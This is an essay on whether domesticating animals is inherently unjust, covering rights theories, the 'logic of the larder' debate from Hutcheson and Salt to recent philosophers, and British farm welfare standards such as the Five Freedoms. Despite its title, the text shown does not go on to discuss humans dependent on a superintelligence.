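# Is domestication inherently unjust? Animal rights theories and what they imply for humans dependent on a superintelligence

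## What domestication is and what it would mean for it to be unjust

Domestication is the breeding of animals over generations to live under human control, and the continuing practice of breeding and keeping them. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1890s about whether the practice benefits the animals or wrongs them. They now disagree about whether it is wrong in itself or only when people do it badly.

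A practice is inherently unjust if it is wrong because of what it is, so that no improvement in treatment could make it right. Slavery is the usual example, because it would still have been wrong if slaves had been given better food and shorter hours. Employment is not inherently unjust, because a job can be fair even though many employers exploit their workers. The question is whether domestication is more like slavery or employment.

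### Domestication, taming and captivity

Domestication happens to a population over many generations, as the University of Illinois explains in its lecture notes *Domestication of the dog and cat*. Taming only gets a single animal used to people, so a tamed wolf's cubs are still born wild.

Captivity is also different from domestication. People in Asia have kept working elephants for thousands of years, but they took most of them from the wild or let them mate with wild elephants, and nobody has ever created an elephant breed. *Domestication and domination* (Szydlowski, Hill and colleagues, 2022) therefore classes these elephants as tame and captive but not domesticated. Some owners nevertheless call their elephants domesticated to get round CITES, the treaty that restricts trade in endangered species. The elephant specialist Richard Lair accepts that elephants are not a domesticated species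 but still prefers to call them domesticated, because livestock departments tend to have more money than conservation bodies. Even controlled breeding may not be enough to make animals domesticated. The definition in EBSCO's *Animal domestication* (2023) excludes zoo animals that people breed, because the breeding serves no functional goal.

Biologists disagree about how to define domestication. The common definition is based on human control of feeding, safety and reproduction, but it fits many populations badly. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 76 and 83% of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. It proposes a definition that doesn't depend on control. Domestication would mean evolution in response to an environment that humans have made, and a domestic population would be one that cannot sustain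 itself anywhere else, which would include house sparrows.

The newer definition may well be better for evolutionary biology, but it is less useful for a dispute about justice. Nobody keeps the sparrow under the eaves, so it has no keeper to complain about. The older definition picks out the cases in which someone exercises power over the animal. The newer proposal's point about dependence still matters for justice, because if a population cannot survive outside human surroundings, a keeper cannot remedy an injustice simply by releasing the animals.

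### The present scale

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, about 1.85% more than in 2023, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). The human population grew by 0.87% over the same period. The great majority of the animals were chickens. Ducks came next at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows together. FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) put 2024 output at 374 million tonnes of meat, 985 million tonnes of milk and 100 million tonnes of eggs.

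The number of animals alive on any one day is smaller, because meat chickens live only weeks. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, estimated in 2019 that farmers were keeping about 31 billion land animals at any given time, 74% of them (roughly 23 billion) on factory farms, though the estimate relies on older figures whose method is unclear. Farmed fish would add between 39 and 216 billion. Compassion in Food Business' *Egg Production* (2023) puts the number of hens kept for eggs in 2020 at 7.9 billion.

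Pets are far fewer. Knight (2026), in *Sustainable Pet Diets*, gives an estimate of 528 million companion dogs and 476 million companion cats worldwide in 2024. In Europe, 49% of households keep a pet, according to *European Pet Population and Market Data 2024* (2026), a report by the pet food industry federation FEDIAF. In the United States, the number of pet dogs rose from an estimated 52.9 million in 1996 to 87.3 million in 2025, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Chart of the month*.

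### Sentience, moral status and rights

A hen can suffer an injustice only if people can owe her something. Most writers in this debate base what people owe animals on sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain, fear and pleasure. Holroyd (2024), in *The Guardianship Account of Animal Justice*, takes sentience and having interests to go together, because a sentient being's life can go well or badly for it. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog because it has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake. Scratching a car may wrong the owner but not the car.

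Some arguments apply only to animals that are more than sentient. The philosophers Healey and Pepper (2025) limit theirs to "subjects of a life", the American philosopher Tom Regan's term for beings with desires, memory, expectations and a welfare of their own. Such animals have preferences and act on them. Healey and Pepper think the evidence shows that most pets are subjects of a life, and they name chickens, dogs, rats, koi carp and geckos. This matters for the question of control because a fence can stop a hen from reaching a hedge she wants to get to, while an animal that felt only comfort and discomfort might have no complaint against a comfortable pen.

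The literature on what moral status requires distinguishes welfare claims from rights. An animal has a welfare claim if people must count its pain and pleasure when deciding what to do, though other interests can outweigh it. A right is harder to override. *Toward a politically appealing egalitarian ethics of animal rights* (Dufresne, 2022) takes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin the idea that some interests matter so much that they deserve protection even from policies that would make the community as a whole better off. The standard example is a surgeon who could kill one person and use the organs to save twelve. The surgeon seems to have a case for doing so if only total welfare counts, but if the person has a right to life, the benefit to the twelve does not settle whether the killing is justified.

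The same structure applies on a farm. Suppose a keeper could sell one hen for slaughter and spend the money on medicine for the rest of the flock. Someone who recognises only welfare claims will weigh the hen's loss against the others' gain and may approve the sale, but someone who thinks the hen has a right not to be killed will not approve it, however much medicine the money buys.

Granting animals rights does not by itself show that nobody may keep them. The British political theorist Alasdair Cochrane, whose position Holroyd sets out, holds that an individual has a right when one of its interests is strong enough to place someone else under a duty. On this view, animals' interests in avoiding suffering and staying alive are strong enough, so Cochrane would prohibit slaughter. But he accepts that humans may own and use animals, and thinks animals can receive justice without being freed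 from ownership. Whether domestication is inherently unjust therefore depends largely on which rights animals have, and in particular on whether they have a right not to be under someone's control.

### Animals as property

A farmed hen or a pet dog is legally property. Her owner may confine her, sell her and, within limits, kill her. In *Is the Domestication of Animals Morally Justifiable?*, an essay on the website Abolitionist Approach, the American legal scholar Gary Francione compares owning a dog to owning a car. On his account, an owner may treat a dog as one of the family, just as a motorist may change the oil every thousand miles, but may also keep her in the yard as a guard dog, with minimal food and shelter and no affection.

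The comparison leaves out some limits on ownership. Holroyd gives the example of a brother's cat, Lollybomb, whom the brother may keep indoors or sell. But Lollybomb is a sentient being under French and EU law, and an owner who broke the welfare rules, which have no equivalent for cars, could lose her. Francione answers that anti-cruelty laws do not apply to the great majority of cruel acts, but this concerns how far the limits reach, not whether they exist.

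Animals could stop being property and still be domesticated. If a parliament abolished the ownership of dogs, the dogs would still need people to feed them and let them out. Holroyd wants roughly this change. Ownership would give way to the kind of guardianship that already exists for children and for adults with dementia, and guardians could still control animals, use them and even profit from them. Francione thinks the word "guardian" means nothing as long as a guardian can have a healthy dog killed. He also holds that breeding pets would still be wrong if pets were no longer property and people had to treat them much as they treat children. Objections to ownership and to domestication therefore need separate arguments, even when the same person makes both.

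### Four things that might be unjust

People who call domestication unjust may object to how it began, how keepers treat the animals, the continuing relation of control and dependence, or the breeding of more animals. To find out which of these could make domestication inherently unjust, one can imagine removing each one and ask whether domestication would still exist.

How domestication began does not settle whether it is unjust today. The chicken's history may be fairly innocent. Lord and colleagues report that dry rice farming attracted red junglefowl to human settlements, and that more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of the human diet. That history does not make a hen in a crowded shed today any better off. Nor does a wrongful origin show that domestication is unjust now. The political philosophers Donaldson and Kymlicka draw a comparison with the transatlantic slave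 trade, a historic wrong that does not make the presence of African Americans in the United States today wrong. Dufresne, who defends their theory, calls the purpose and process of domestication a moral catastrophe and concludes that people should now make their relations with domesticated animals just. Francione asks what sense it makes to perpetuate a mistake, but that objection works only if breeding a dog today repeats the original wrong, which needs a separate argument.

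Bad treatment causes most of the suffering, and it could also end without ending domestication. A practice can be cruel nearly everywhere without being inherently cruel. Slaughter for food is a form of bad treatment, not part of domestication itself, since hundreds of millions of people keep dogs and cats with no intention of eating them. If such killing is always wrong, then so is almost the whole meat industry, but keeping animals could still be acceptable.

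Harm bred into an animal's body is a harder case, because treating the animal well later cannot remove it. One of Francione's rescued dogs is blind and deaf because a breeder crossed grey shelties to get a white coat that sells for more. But breeders could give up such lines and go on breeding healthier ones. The objection applies to much actual breeding, but not all of it.

Domestication always involves control and dependence. If nobody decided where the animals lived, what they ate and whether they mated, they would be feral or wild. So if this relation is unjust, it is unjust even with the kindest keeper. Healey and Pepper argue for something close to that in *Pets, power, and legitimacy* (2025). They object, among other things, that power over pets sets back the animals' interest in controlling their own bodies, actions and surroundings, and that heavy dependence exposes them to risks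 of harm. Donaldson and Kymlicka draw a different conclusion from the same dependence. They argue that because humans brought dogs into their society and bred them to need people, humans have obligations to dogs that they do not have to wolves.

Breeding is just as essential, since without new births domestication ends when the last living generation dies. It should be considered separately from control because someone can object to breeding but accept control, at least for a time, as Francione does. Francione thinks animals alive now have a claim to care, and lives with five rescued dogs, but would not let the last two dogs in the universe breed. One difficulty with objecting to breeding is that the animal would not otherwise have existed, so it is not obvious whom the breeder has wronged.

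If domestication is inherently unjust, the injustice would have to lie in control or breeding, but this argument doesn't show that either is unjust. Parents deliberately bring dependent beings into the world and control almost every part of their early lives, and few people think this is unjust.

### Three positions and twenty hens

Abolitionism is the view that all use of animals should end. Francione counts breeding domesticated animals as use. He would have people care for the domesticated animals now alive and prevent further births, which critics call extinctionism.

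Donaldson and Kymlicka propose co-citizenship, which would make domesticated animals members of a political community shared with humans, with rights of residence, representation and participation. Humans could not kill the animals for food, but they could keep living together on terms that the animals' preferences help to shape.

Welfarism is the view that using animals is acceptable if people treat them well enough. Welfarists disagree about what treatment is good enough, and about whether it can include a painless death after a good life.

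We can compare these positions using two versions of an example. Twenty hens live on good pasture, with shelter, company and a vet when they need one. In version A, their keeper kills them painlessly at three years old, when a healthy hen would probably live a good while longer. In version B, the keeper never kills or sells them, but controls their breeding and movement.

Few of the world's hens live like this. The conditions are deliberately generous because if domestication itself is unjust, it should be unjust in a good field as well as in a shed. Version A includes killing, which a welfarist and a believer in rights could disagree about even if they agreed on every fact about how the hens live. Version B has no killing, but the keeper still decides which eggs will hatch and where the fence runs, so anyone who thinks the hens have a complaint has to base it on that control.

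## Does an animal gain by being bred? The dispute from 1896 onward

Breeding differs from everything else a keeper does to an animal because it brings the animal into existence. Some defenders of meat eating have concluded that animals gain from meat eating, since nobody would otherwise have bred them. If this "larder argument" is sound, the keeper of the twenty hens did each of them a favour by letting her hatch, and breeding could hardly be wrong in itself.

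Francis Hutcheson, the Scottish philosopher who taught Adam Smith, came close to arguing that animals gain by being bred in a 1747 passage that the economist Daniel Klein reproduces on Econlib. Hutcheson argues mainly from exchange. Tame animals would die of hunger, cold or predators without human care, so they owe people labour in return, and those that cannot work owe milk or wool. If people would otherwise starve, they may eat the animals too, because a quick slaughter hurts less than a natural death. Hutcheson adds later that far fewer of these animals would come into life if people could not use them. The argument from exchange compares two lives that the same animal might have, one with protection and one without. An Econlib reader objects that the animals need protecting largely because people bred them to be docile, but the comparison itself makes sense. The remark about numbers compares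 an animal's life with no life at all, and the later dispute is about whether that comparison is possible.

The British philosopher D. G. Ritchie made the same point in *Natural Rights* (1895). If everyone were vegetarian, he asked, "would there be any sheep or cattle, well cared for, and guarded against starvation?" The best-known version is by the critic Leslie Stephen, who wrote in *Social Rights and Duties* (1896) that the pig "has a stronger interest than any one in the demand for bacon." The pig dies early, Stephen argued, but "makes a good bargain of it", because keepers who have every reason to want him healthy give him a good sty and plenty to eat.

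Stephen was writing about evolution and ethics, and used the pig as an example of how species depend on each other even when one eats the other. But he also observes in the essay, awkwardly for the argument, that a species can die out without any of its members suffering. If boys took all the eggs of some bird species, the birds themselves might not be hurt. Similarly, if demand for bacon fell slowly, farmers would breed fewer pigs each year and no living pig need be worse off, so it is unclear which pig has the strong interest in that demand.

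Henry Salt, a former Eton schoolmaster, pressed this question for more than thirty years. He founded the Humanitarian League, a reform group that campaigned against flogging as well as slaughterhouses. Ritchie had been replying to Salt's book *Animals' Rights* (1892). Salt called the argument "the logic of the larder" in *The Humanities of Diet* (1914). *Taking Life* (2011), a chapter by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, names the American writer Michael Pollan and the British chef Hugh Fearnley-Whittingstall as recent defenders of the argument.

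### The argument in steps

Neither Ritchie nor Stephen set the argument out in full. It needs something like the following steps.

1. If people stopped eating pork, farmers would stop breeding pigs, and the pigs they would have bred would never exist.
2. Those pigs have lives that are worth living overall, even counting the early death.
3. Coming into existence benefits anyone whose life is worth living.
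4. So people who eat pork benefit pigs.
5. A practice that benefits an animal overall does not wrong it.
6. So people who eat pork do not wrong pigs.

Step 1 is an economic claim, and it is mostly true. The philosopher Nicolas Delon explains in the *Encyclopedia of Food and Agricultural Ethics* that slaughtering and selling one generation pays for the next. The argument also works for pets, if we replace demand for pork with demand for pets. Step 5 is easy to miss because Stephen's talk of a good bargain makes it sound as if the pig had agreed to the terms.

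### Whether existence can be a benefit

Salt attacked step 3 in *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896), first arguing that the pig could not have made a bargain to be butchered in exchange for life, because it did not yet exist. Two years later the surgeon Henry Thompson wrote that people almost universally "accept" life as a precious heritage. Salt replied in *The Sanctity of Life* (1898) that nobody can accept something without the option of refusing it.

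This refutes the idea of a bargain, but a defender of the larder argument doesn't need one. A vet who vaccinates a puppy benefits her without any agreement. Salt therefore also had to argue that nobody can compare existence with non-existence. We can describe a life as happy or unhappy, but someone who does not exist has no condition to describe. In the 1914 version, Salt says that a living person may be glad to have lived, but "must first have the terra firma of existence to argue from".

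Whether Salt is right depends on what a benefit is. On a comparative account, an event benefits someone if it leaves them better off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose we could score a hen's welfare over her whole life, with 10 for the good things in it and 4 for the bad, which leaves 6. A vet who raises the total to 8 has given her a benefit of 2. To work out the benefit of hatching, we would have to subtract her score if she had never hatched. She would then have no score, not even zero, because zero is the score of a life in which good and bad exactly balance, and a hen who never exists has no life. On this account, therefore, Salt is right.

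On a non-comparative account, existence is good for someone if the good in their life outweighs the bad. The hen's life scores 6, so existing is good for her, and we don't have to say how she would have fared had she never existed. Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, reports that many philosophers now accept this account. Tatjana Višak, who has written a book on killing happy animals, rejects it and holds that coming into existence can neither harm nor benefit anyone.

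The main reason to doubt Salt and Višak's view is that it seems to imply that creating a miserable being does not harm it. Singer raised this problem in *Salt of the Earth* (1990), a review of an anthology of Salt's writings. He described a couple who know that, because of a genetic defect, any child they have will suffer great pain for six months and then die. If creating a being cannot benefit it, then presumably creating it cannot harm it either, and the couple would do nothing bad by conceiving. Singer thought Salt would surely have rejected that conclusion. But if creating a miserable child is bad because it harms the child, why isn't creating a happy child good because it benefits the child?

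Saying that it is good to create happy beings also raises a problem. If the happiness of extra people counts in favour of creating them, couples might have a duty to have as many children as possible, even if this made lives somewhat worse on average, and few people believe that. Most seem to think there is a strong reason not to create miserable beings and little or no reason to create happy ones, but it is difficult to find a principle that explains both.

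In *The Logic of the Larder* (2019), a chapter of a book on animal rights and meat, the philosopher Andy Lamey argues that an outcome can be morally good, in the sense of being a duty or going beyond duty, only if failing to bring it about would be bad for someone. The couple can therefore have a duty to refrain from conceiving, because if they conceive, there will be a child for whom this is very bad. But if a farmer doesn't breed a happy pig, this is bad for no one, so breeding her is not a good deed. The larder argument can then no longer rely on the claim that meat eaters do animals a service.

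But Lamey's principle seems to face a problem when a breeder chooses which animals to create. Suppose a breeder can hatch chicks from a healthy line or a weak-boned one, and even the weak-boned birds would have lives just worth living. If the breeder picks the weak-boned line, nobody is worse off, because those birds would not otherwise have existed and the healthy ones never exist. The principle therefore seems to imply that picking the healthy line would not have been morally better, which is hard to believe. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, sets out Parfit's own pair of cases. In one, a person does not bother to cure a defect in a fetus. In the other, a person has a sickly child because they do not bother to have a different, healthier child instead. Parfit thought the two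 acts equally wrong, although only the first leaves a particular child worse off than it could have been.

One might take Parfit's cases to show that good lives add value to the world even if they benefit no one in particular. Singer, who once sided with Salt, came to hold a similar view and now concedes that some meat eating may be permissible if it leads to enough happy animals. But this view implies only that the world is better for containing a happy pig, which does not show that the pig itself has an interest in people eating bacon.

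Heikkinen suggests that defenders of meat can avoid the whole problem by claiming only that an animal has no complaint about being created if its existence is not worse than non-existence. Even someone who thinks existence can never be a benefit can agree to that. This weaker claim might show that breeding a contented hen does her no wrong, but it cannot show that people who refuse to buy eggs deprive hens of anything.

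The puzzle about miserable and happy lives has no agreed answer. The non-comparative account seems more natural, since we do say that a wretched life is bad for the one who lives it, and it would be odd if only bad lives could count. Still, one can hold that a good life is good for the hen without holding that anybody had a reason to start it. Salt liked to quote the Roman poet Lucretius, who could be right in suggesting both that anyone already born will want to go on living and that there is no harm in never having been born.

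### Whether farmed animals have lives worth living

Step 2 would matter even if philosophers settled step 3. Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan argue in a 2005 paper on "the illogic of the larder" that many farm animals probably have lives not worth living, according to the paper's summary as quoted in a reader comment on Econlib. If so, buying their meat causes animals to be born into bad lives, and the larder argument becomes an argument against buying it.

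If no animal on a factory farm has a life worth living and all other farmed land animals do, the Sentience Institute's estimate of the extent of factory farming implies that the larder argument covers only about 8 billion farmed land animals, roughly a quarter of those alive at any one time. The true figure could be higher, because some animals in intensive systems may have lives that are just worth living, or lower, because many animals on small farms are lame, sick or hungry.

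A life is worth starting if the good in it outweighs the bad from birth to death, counting both a bad journey to the slaughterhouse and every ordinary afternoon in the straw. It is difficult to say which lives meet this standard, because nobody has a unit for adding up the good and the bad, but extreme cases are easier to judge. The hens in our example, who have pasture, company and a vet, very likely have lives worth starting, while a bird who spends most of her life in pain does not, however well fed she is.

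Defenders of farming have often used an easier test, which is whether farm animals live better than wild ones. Hutcheson and Thompson both used it, and Thompson thought that farm animals had more comfort and less pain than the wild breeds of prairie and forest. Salt replied by quoting the naturalists W. H. Hudson and Alfred Russel Wallace, who believed that wild animals mostly lead happy lives and die quickly. Each side probably overestimated how well the animals it cited lived. The test is also the wrong one, because a farm pig would not have been a wild boar if the farmer hadn't bred it, and its life can be better than a wild boar's and still be bad.

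Thompson also claimed that slaughter was almost instantaneous and painless, then added "or it should be so". Salt enjoyed this qualification because it meant Thompson was defending slaughter as it should be, rather than as it was. The same mistake is easy to make today. The larder argument may well hold for a pig raised on a very good farm, but that doesn't justify buying ordinary bacon.

### Wild animals and the use of land

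Besides citing the misery of farm animals, Matheny and Chan argue that some farm animals, even if their own lives are good, prevent a significant number of wild animals from existing, because farming takes up land. If existence benefits a cow, it also benefits the voles and other wild animals that could have lived on that land.

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten hectares of pasture hold 20 cattle and 300 wild birds and mammals. If people ate plants instead of beef, they could grow the same amount of food on a small part of the land and leave the rest to woodland, and the ten hectares would then hold no cattle and 700 wild animals. If each steer has a welfare of 10 a year and each wild animal a welfare of 1, the pasture produces 500 (200 from the cattle and 300 from the wild animals), while the woodland and crops produce 700, so eating beef reduces total welfare. With these populations,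 the pasture holds 20 more cattle but 400 fewer wild animals, so it produces more welfare only if a steer's welfare is more than twenty times a wild animal's.

Beef looks much better if wild lives are mostly bad. Many small animals have huge numbers of young, most of which soon starve or get eaten. If each wild animal has a welfare of –1, the pasture produces 200 minus 300, which is –100, and the woodland and crops produce –700. Carl Shulman has drawn attention to this problem, according to *Logic of the larder*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some animal advocates believe that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy but also promote vegan diets, which may increase the number of wild animals. Nobody can be sure whether the average welfare of a wild animal is positive or negative, so displacement does not settle the matter.

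This doubt applies less to Matheny and Chan's remaining point. Even if farm animals have good lives and displace no others, people could use the same resources to bring far more animals into existence. Someone who wanted to create as many happy animals as possible would not choose cattle, which need a great deal of land and feed, and might do better to keep thousands of mice in comfortable conditions. Salt had already argued in 1898 that raising beef to create more life would leave less human life, because land used for grain and fruit feeds many more people than land used for cattle.

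These replies work against anyone who thinks that people should produce as much good life as they can. Stephen left himself open to them by counting "a greater amount of life supported on the planet" as a gain. But a defender of good farms doesn't have to count that as a gain. Giving a friend a book benefits the friend, even though the same money would have bought two cheaper books for somebody else. The friend has no reason to complain, and the same may be true of the pig.

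### What a gift of life would justify

Even if a pig has a good life and existence benefits him, the argument still needs step 5, which infers from this benefit that the farmer does him no wrong. Salt thought this step would justify almost anything. Fox hunters said that foxes would have died out in England if hunters had not preserved them. In 1883 the politician Herbert Maxwell told the House of Commons that a blue rock, a pigeon used in shooting matches, would prefer living and being shot at to not living at all. W. E. Forster answered that the House had to consider a blue rock that already existed, not one that did not yet exist. Salt repeated that answer for decades, and in *The Dictum of the Dean* (1929) he concluded that once an animal exists, people have duties to it, whatever it might have "preferred".

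The argument would also apply to humans. Slave-breeders, cruel parents, and cannibals who bred people for food could all say that those they brought into existence owed them their lives. Robison-Greene (2022), in *Meat Replacements and the Logic of the Larder*, notes that a defender might reply that humans are different because they have a sense of their own past and future and understand death. Robison-Greene answers that animals also make plans, avoid death and in many species grieve. Heikkinen's answer is more damaging. If some difference between humans and pigs makes it acceptable to kill pigs, then that difference justifies the killing, and the fact that the pigs would not otherwise have existed is irrelevant.

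The philosopher Abelard Podgorski has developed a version that, as Heikkinen explains, grants that animals have the same moral status as humans and that death harms them. It defends only the people who buy meat. A farmer can breed a pig and then decide not to cage or kill him, so a pig who is caged or killed has a complaint against the farmer. A shopper has no such choice, because the bacon comes from a pig who is already dead, and buying it only leads farmers to breed more pigs later. Podgorski argues that if those pigs have lives worth living, they have no complaint against the shopper, because they would never have existed if the shopper had not bought the bacon.

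Podgorski gives a human example. An oracle tells you that if you buy a certain chocolate bar, a chain of events will lead to the birth of a boy called Theodore. His family will treat him cruelly and he will die young, but he will be glad to have lived. Podgorski thinks you may buy the chocolate, though Theodore's family still wrongs him. The example may be too different from buying meat, because people who buy bacon are paying for the slaughter, while you would not be paying Theodore's family to be cruel.

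One of Heikkinen's other objections is that the defence fails for milk. A dairy cow first gives birth at about two years old and can give milk until she is between four and six, so demand can reach the farmer while she is alive. The farmer will probably respond by making her pregnant again. The shopper therefore affects a cow who already exists and would have existed without the further pregnancy. If this is right, milk is harder to defend than meat, which is the reverse of what most vegetarians assume.

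Even if Podgorski is right about shoppers, the argument does not help keepers. Suppose a couple have a daughter because they want unpaid help on their farm. She has a happy childhood, but when she turns eighteen they tell her that she may not leave or earn wages, and that she has no grounds for complaint because they would never have had her otherwise. They are right about why she was conceived. On a scale where any life above zero is worth living, her life on these terms will score 60, but it would score 90 if they let her go. She may have reason to be glad that she exists. But her parents are making her life 30 points worse than it would otherwise be, and both of the possible lives being compared are hers.

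The hens' keeper is in the same position. When a hen in version A turns three, the keeper can still choose to let her live rather than kill her, even though she hatched only because of the egg business. Philosophers disagree about how much a hen loses by a painless death, but the keeper cannot avoid that question by pointing out that she would not have hatched without the business. If the hens in version B would do better with a larger field, their keeper cannot justify the fence that way either.

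Dependence is different, because some of it comes with the hen's body. Breeders made her ancestors into birds that need shelter and feed, and nobody could have given this particular hen a life as a junglefowl. If her life is worth living, it is hard to see how she could complain of being born dependent, any more than a child can complain of an inherited condition without which a different child would have been born. A breeder who could have chosen a hardier line may still have chosen badly, as Parfit's cases suggest. But how the keeper handles her dependence after she hatches is a separate decision, and this same hen could have been treated better.

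## Good husbandry as the standard, from 1965

If keeping animals is acceptable when people do it well, someone has to decide what counts as doing it well. After the campaigner Ruth Harrison attacked factory farming in *Animal Machines* (1964), the British government gave this task to a committee under the zoologist Rogers Brambell, which reported in December 1965. Its best-known recommendation, quoted in the animal charity Brooke's *Fifty years of the Five Freedoms* (2015), was that an animal should be free to stand up, lie down, turn around, groom itself and stretch its limbs.

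These freedoms are so small that a hen could have all of them in a cage not much wider than her wingspan. But many farm animals had less, and the government was cautious about giving them more. In its reply in August 1966, it promised a code of practice advising that calves and beef cattle in stalls or on tethers should "normally" be able to groom their flanks (Hansard, 1966).

In *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology* (1967), Brambell said that all domestication involves some restraint and that intensive farming takes restraint to its extreme. He quoted his committee's view that people who have a creature wholly and continuously under their control must accept total responsibility for it. On this view, control doesn't in itself wrong the animal, but a farmer who has more control owes the animal more.

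Farmers often argued that an animal that grows fast or lays well cannot be suffering. Brambell answered that active people also put on weight when forced to sit still, and do not take this as a sign of contentment. He was angrier about the demand for scientific proof of suffering before anything changed, since no parent waits for a measurement before helping a child in pain.

### The Five Freedoms and the quality-of-life scale

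In 1979 the government set up the Farm Animal Welfare Council, an independent advisory body, which expanded Brambell's list of movements into the Five Freedoms. Its *Report on Priorities for Animal Welfare Research and Development* (1993) lists them as follows, with the means of providing each.

1. Freedom from thirst, hunger and malnutrition, through fresh water and a healthy diet.
2. Freedom from discomfort, through shelter and a comfortable place to rest.
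3. Freedom from pain, injury or disease, through prevention or quick diagnosis and treatment.
4. Freedom to express normal behaviour, through enough space, proper facilities and the company of the animal's own kind.
5. Freedom from fear and distress, through conditions that avoid mental suffering.

The Farm Animal Welfare Council described the Five Freedoms as ideal states, to guide improvements "within the proper constraints of an efficient livestock industry". No farm could fully achieve them, because even a vaccination frightens a hen. The freedoms can also conflict. A hen who ranges outdoors can behave more normally than a caged hen, but she may meet more parasites and foxes. The Five Freedoms help a farmer find faults, but they do not show whether an animal's life is good enough overall.

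The Council tried to fill this gap with the *FAWC Report on Farm Animal Welfare in Great Britain* (2009), which proposed judging an animal's whole life from the animal's own point of view. It distinguished between a life not worth living, a life worth living (one in which good experiences outweigh bad ones), and a good life. The Council wanted a life worth living to be the legal minimum for every farm animal, and a growing number to have a good life, well above that minimum.

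*The Farm Animal Welfare Council (FAWC)* (2023), by the animal lawyers' association ALAW, lists the Council's signs of a life not worth living. An assessor should ask whether a farming system causes severe negative mental states, frustrates normal behaviour, prevents positive experiences, physically debilitates the animal or fails to meet its bodily and mental needs. For a good life, the Council looked for opportunities for comfort, pleasure, interest and confidence. An opportunity here is something an animal doesn't need for biological fitness but values enough to use.

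Finding out what animals value takes experiments. By 1993 researchers had found that hens about to lay will keep working to reach a nest even as it takes more effort. They had also measured how much hens and cockerels want a mate by how heavy a door the birds will push through to reach one.

In *Is 'a life worth living' a concept worth having?* (2011), the vet James Yeates points out a gap in the scale, since a life can fail to be worth living without being bad. Its good and bad experiences might cancel out, or the animal might have no experiences at all. Yeates uses "a life worth avoiding" for a life in which bad experiences outweigh good ones. The distinction matters for breeding because an animal unable to feel anything would not have a life worth avoiding.

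### How an assessor would score the twenty hens

The 2009 scale does not specify what an inspector should look for in a henhouse. In *Towards a 'Good Life' for Farm Animals*, Edgar, Mullan and colleagues (2013) used published research and advice from twelve experts to draw up a scoring table covering thirteen needs of laying hens. For each need, a farm scores zero if it only meets the law and official codes, and one to three points if it provides more, so the maximum is 39.

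Suppose an assessor visits the twenty hens on their good pasture. The law of 2013 required one nest for every seven hens, so the keeper would need three nests. To earn one point, the keeper needs one for every five hens, or four nests. For two points, the nests must also differ in place or appearance, so that each hen can find one she prefers. For three, the hens must also have a choice of nesting material, such as wood shavings or oat husks. The assessor would also check the perches, the food, the dustbathing areas and whether shrubs start within three metres of the henhouse door, because hens are reluctant to cross open ground.

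The twenty hens would probably score far better than most. Edgar and colleagues tried the table on twelve farms. The caged system scored above the legal minimum on only three of the thirteen needs, barns on nine and free range on all thirteen, though one free-range farm did so on only nine. Stokes, Mullan and colleagues (2020), in *Economic and Welfare Impacts of Providing Good Life Opportunities to Farm Animals*, then applied the table to 49 cage-free farms in the UK. The average score was 12.6 out of 39 and the best was 24. A full score would have cost an estimated £27.23 per dozen eggs, but farms could have roughly doubled their scores without spending more.

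Good facilities do not guarantee contented hens, so assessors also look at the birds. Stokes and colleagues had assessors rate each flock with words such as "calm", "bored" and "fearful". Flocks on higher-scoring farms seemed to be in a better mood (correlation 0.36), but their feather loss was no lower. This is only modest support for the table, because the same assessors judged both the facilities and the mood, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

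The hens would score the same in version A, where the keeper kills them at three, as in version B, where they live on. The Farm Animal Welfare Council's scale takes account of how an animal dies, but its definition gives no explicit moral value to a longer life, as the Council's *Education communication and knowledge application in relation to farm animal welfare* acknowledges. A life that is good until three still counts as a good life. The scale doesn't settle whether the hen loses anything by dying then, which is a question about the ethics of slaughter.

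The keeper's control over breeding doesn't affect the score either. The experts whom Edgar and colleagues consulted considered letting hens raise their own chicks, but hens stop laying while they do so, and the experts agreed that the standards had to be compatible with production. A hen with full marks may therefore never sit on a clutch of eggs. Brambell thought that taking the eggs away was a fairly mild restriction because without them the urge to brood never arises, whereas a cockerel in a low cage wants to crow and cannot stand up to do it. He may well be right about stress, but by his reasoning, a keeper can also remove a ground for complaint by preventing the animal from ever wanting something.

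### What the newer standards have changed

The main change since 1965 is that welfare scientists now look for good experiences as well as the absence of bad ones. *Advancing a "Good Life" for Farm Animals* (Rowe and Mullan, 2022) extends the scoring method to beef cattle, meat chickens and pigs, and defines a good life as one in which positive experiences far outweigh negative ones.

The law has changed more slowly. An Act of 1968 made it an offence to cause livestock on farms unnecessary pain or distress. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 extended this protection to all kept animals and required keepers to meet an animal's needs as far as good practice demands. Farm practice can lag behind too. Britain planned to ban trimming hens' beaks in December 2010, but the Council advised waiting until farmers could show that hens in untrimmed flocks would not peck each other to death. In the winter of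 2013–14, Stokes and colleagues studied 49 cage-free farms in certification schemes and found that 37 had trimmed birds.

### Respecting an animal's nature

The American philosopher Bernard Rollin gave good husbandry a philosophical basis. He borrowed Aristotle's word *telos* for the needs and interests that make a pig a pig. A pig's telos includes rooting in earth and living with other pigs, so a farmer who prevents this harms her even if she stays healthy. Rollin thought that traditional farmers had to respect an animal's telos, because animals kept in the wrong conditions fell ill and lost them money. Antibiotics and vaccines then let farmers profit from animals whose lives went badly. On this account, domestication is acceptable and industrial farming is at fault.

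Rollin may describe traditional farming too favorably, since farmers castrated and branded animals without pain relief long before there were antibiotics. In 2008 the Council was still urging sheep farmers to consider whether they needed to castrate lambs at all.

A more basic difficulty is that breeders can change an animal's telos. Brambell was struck by how much of their wild ancestors' behaviour farm animals keep after thousands of years, but he also wondered why breeders had done so little to produce docile hens suited to intensive farms. Rollin accepted that changing an animal's nature is not wrong in itself, provided that the new animals are no worse off than their parents. Hens bred without the urge to nest would be better off in a cage than hens that want a nest and cannot have one, though Rollin would still have preferred to change the cage rather than the hens.

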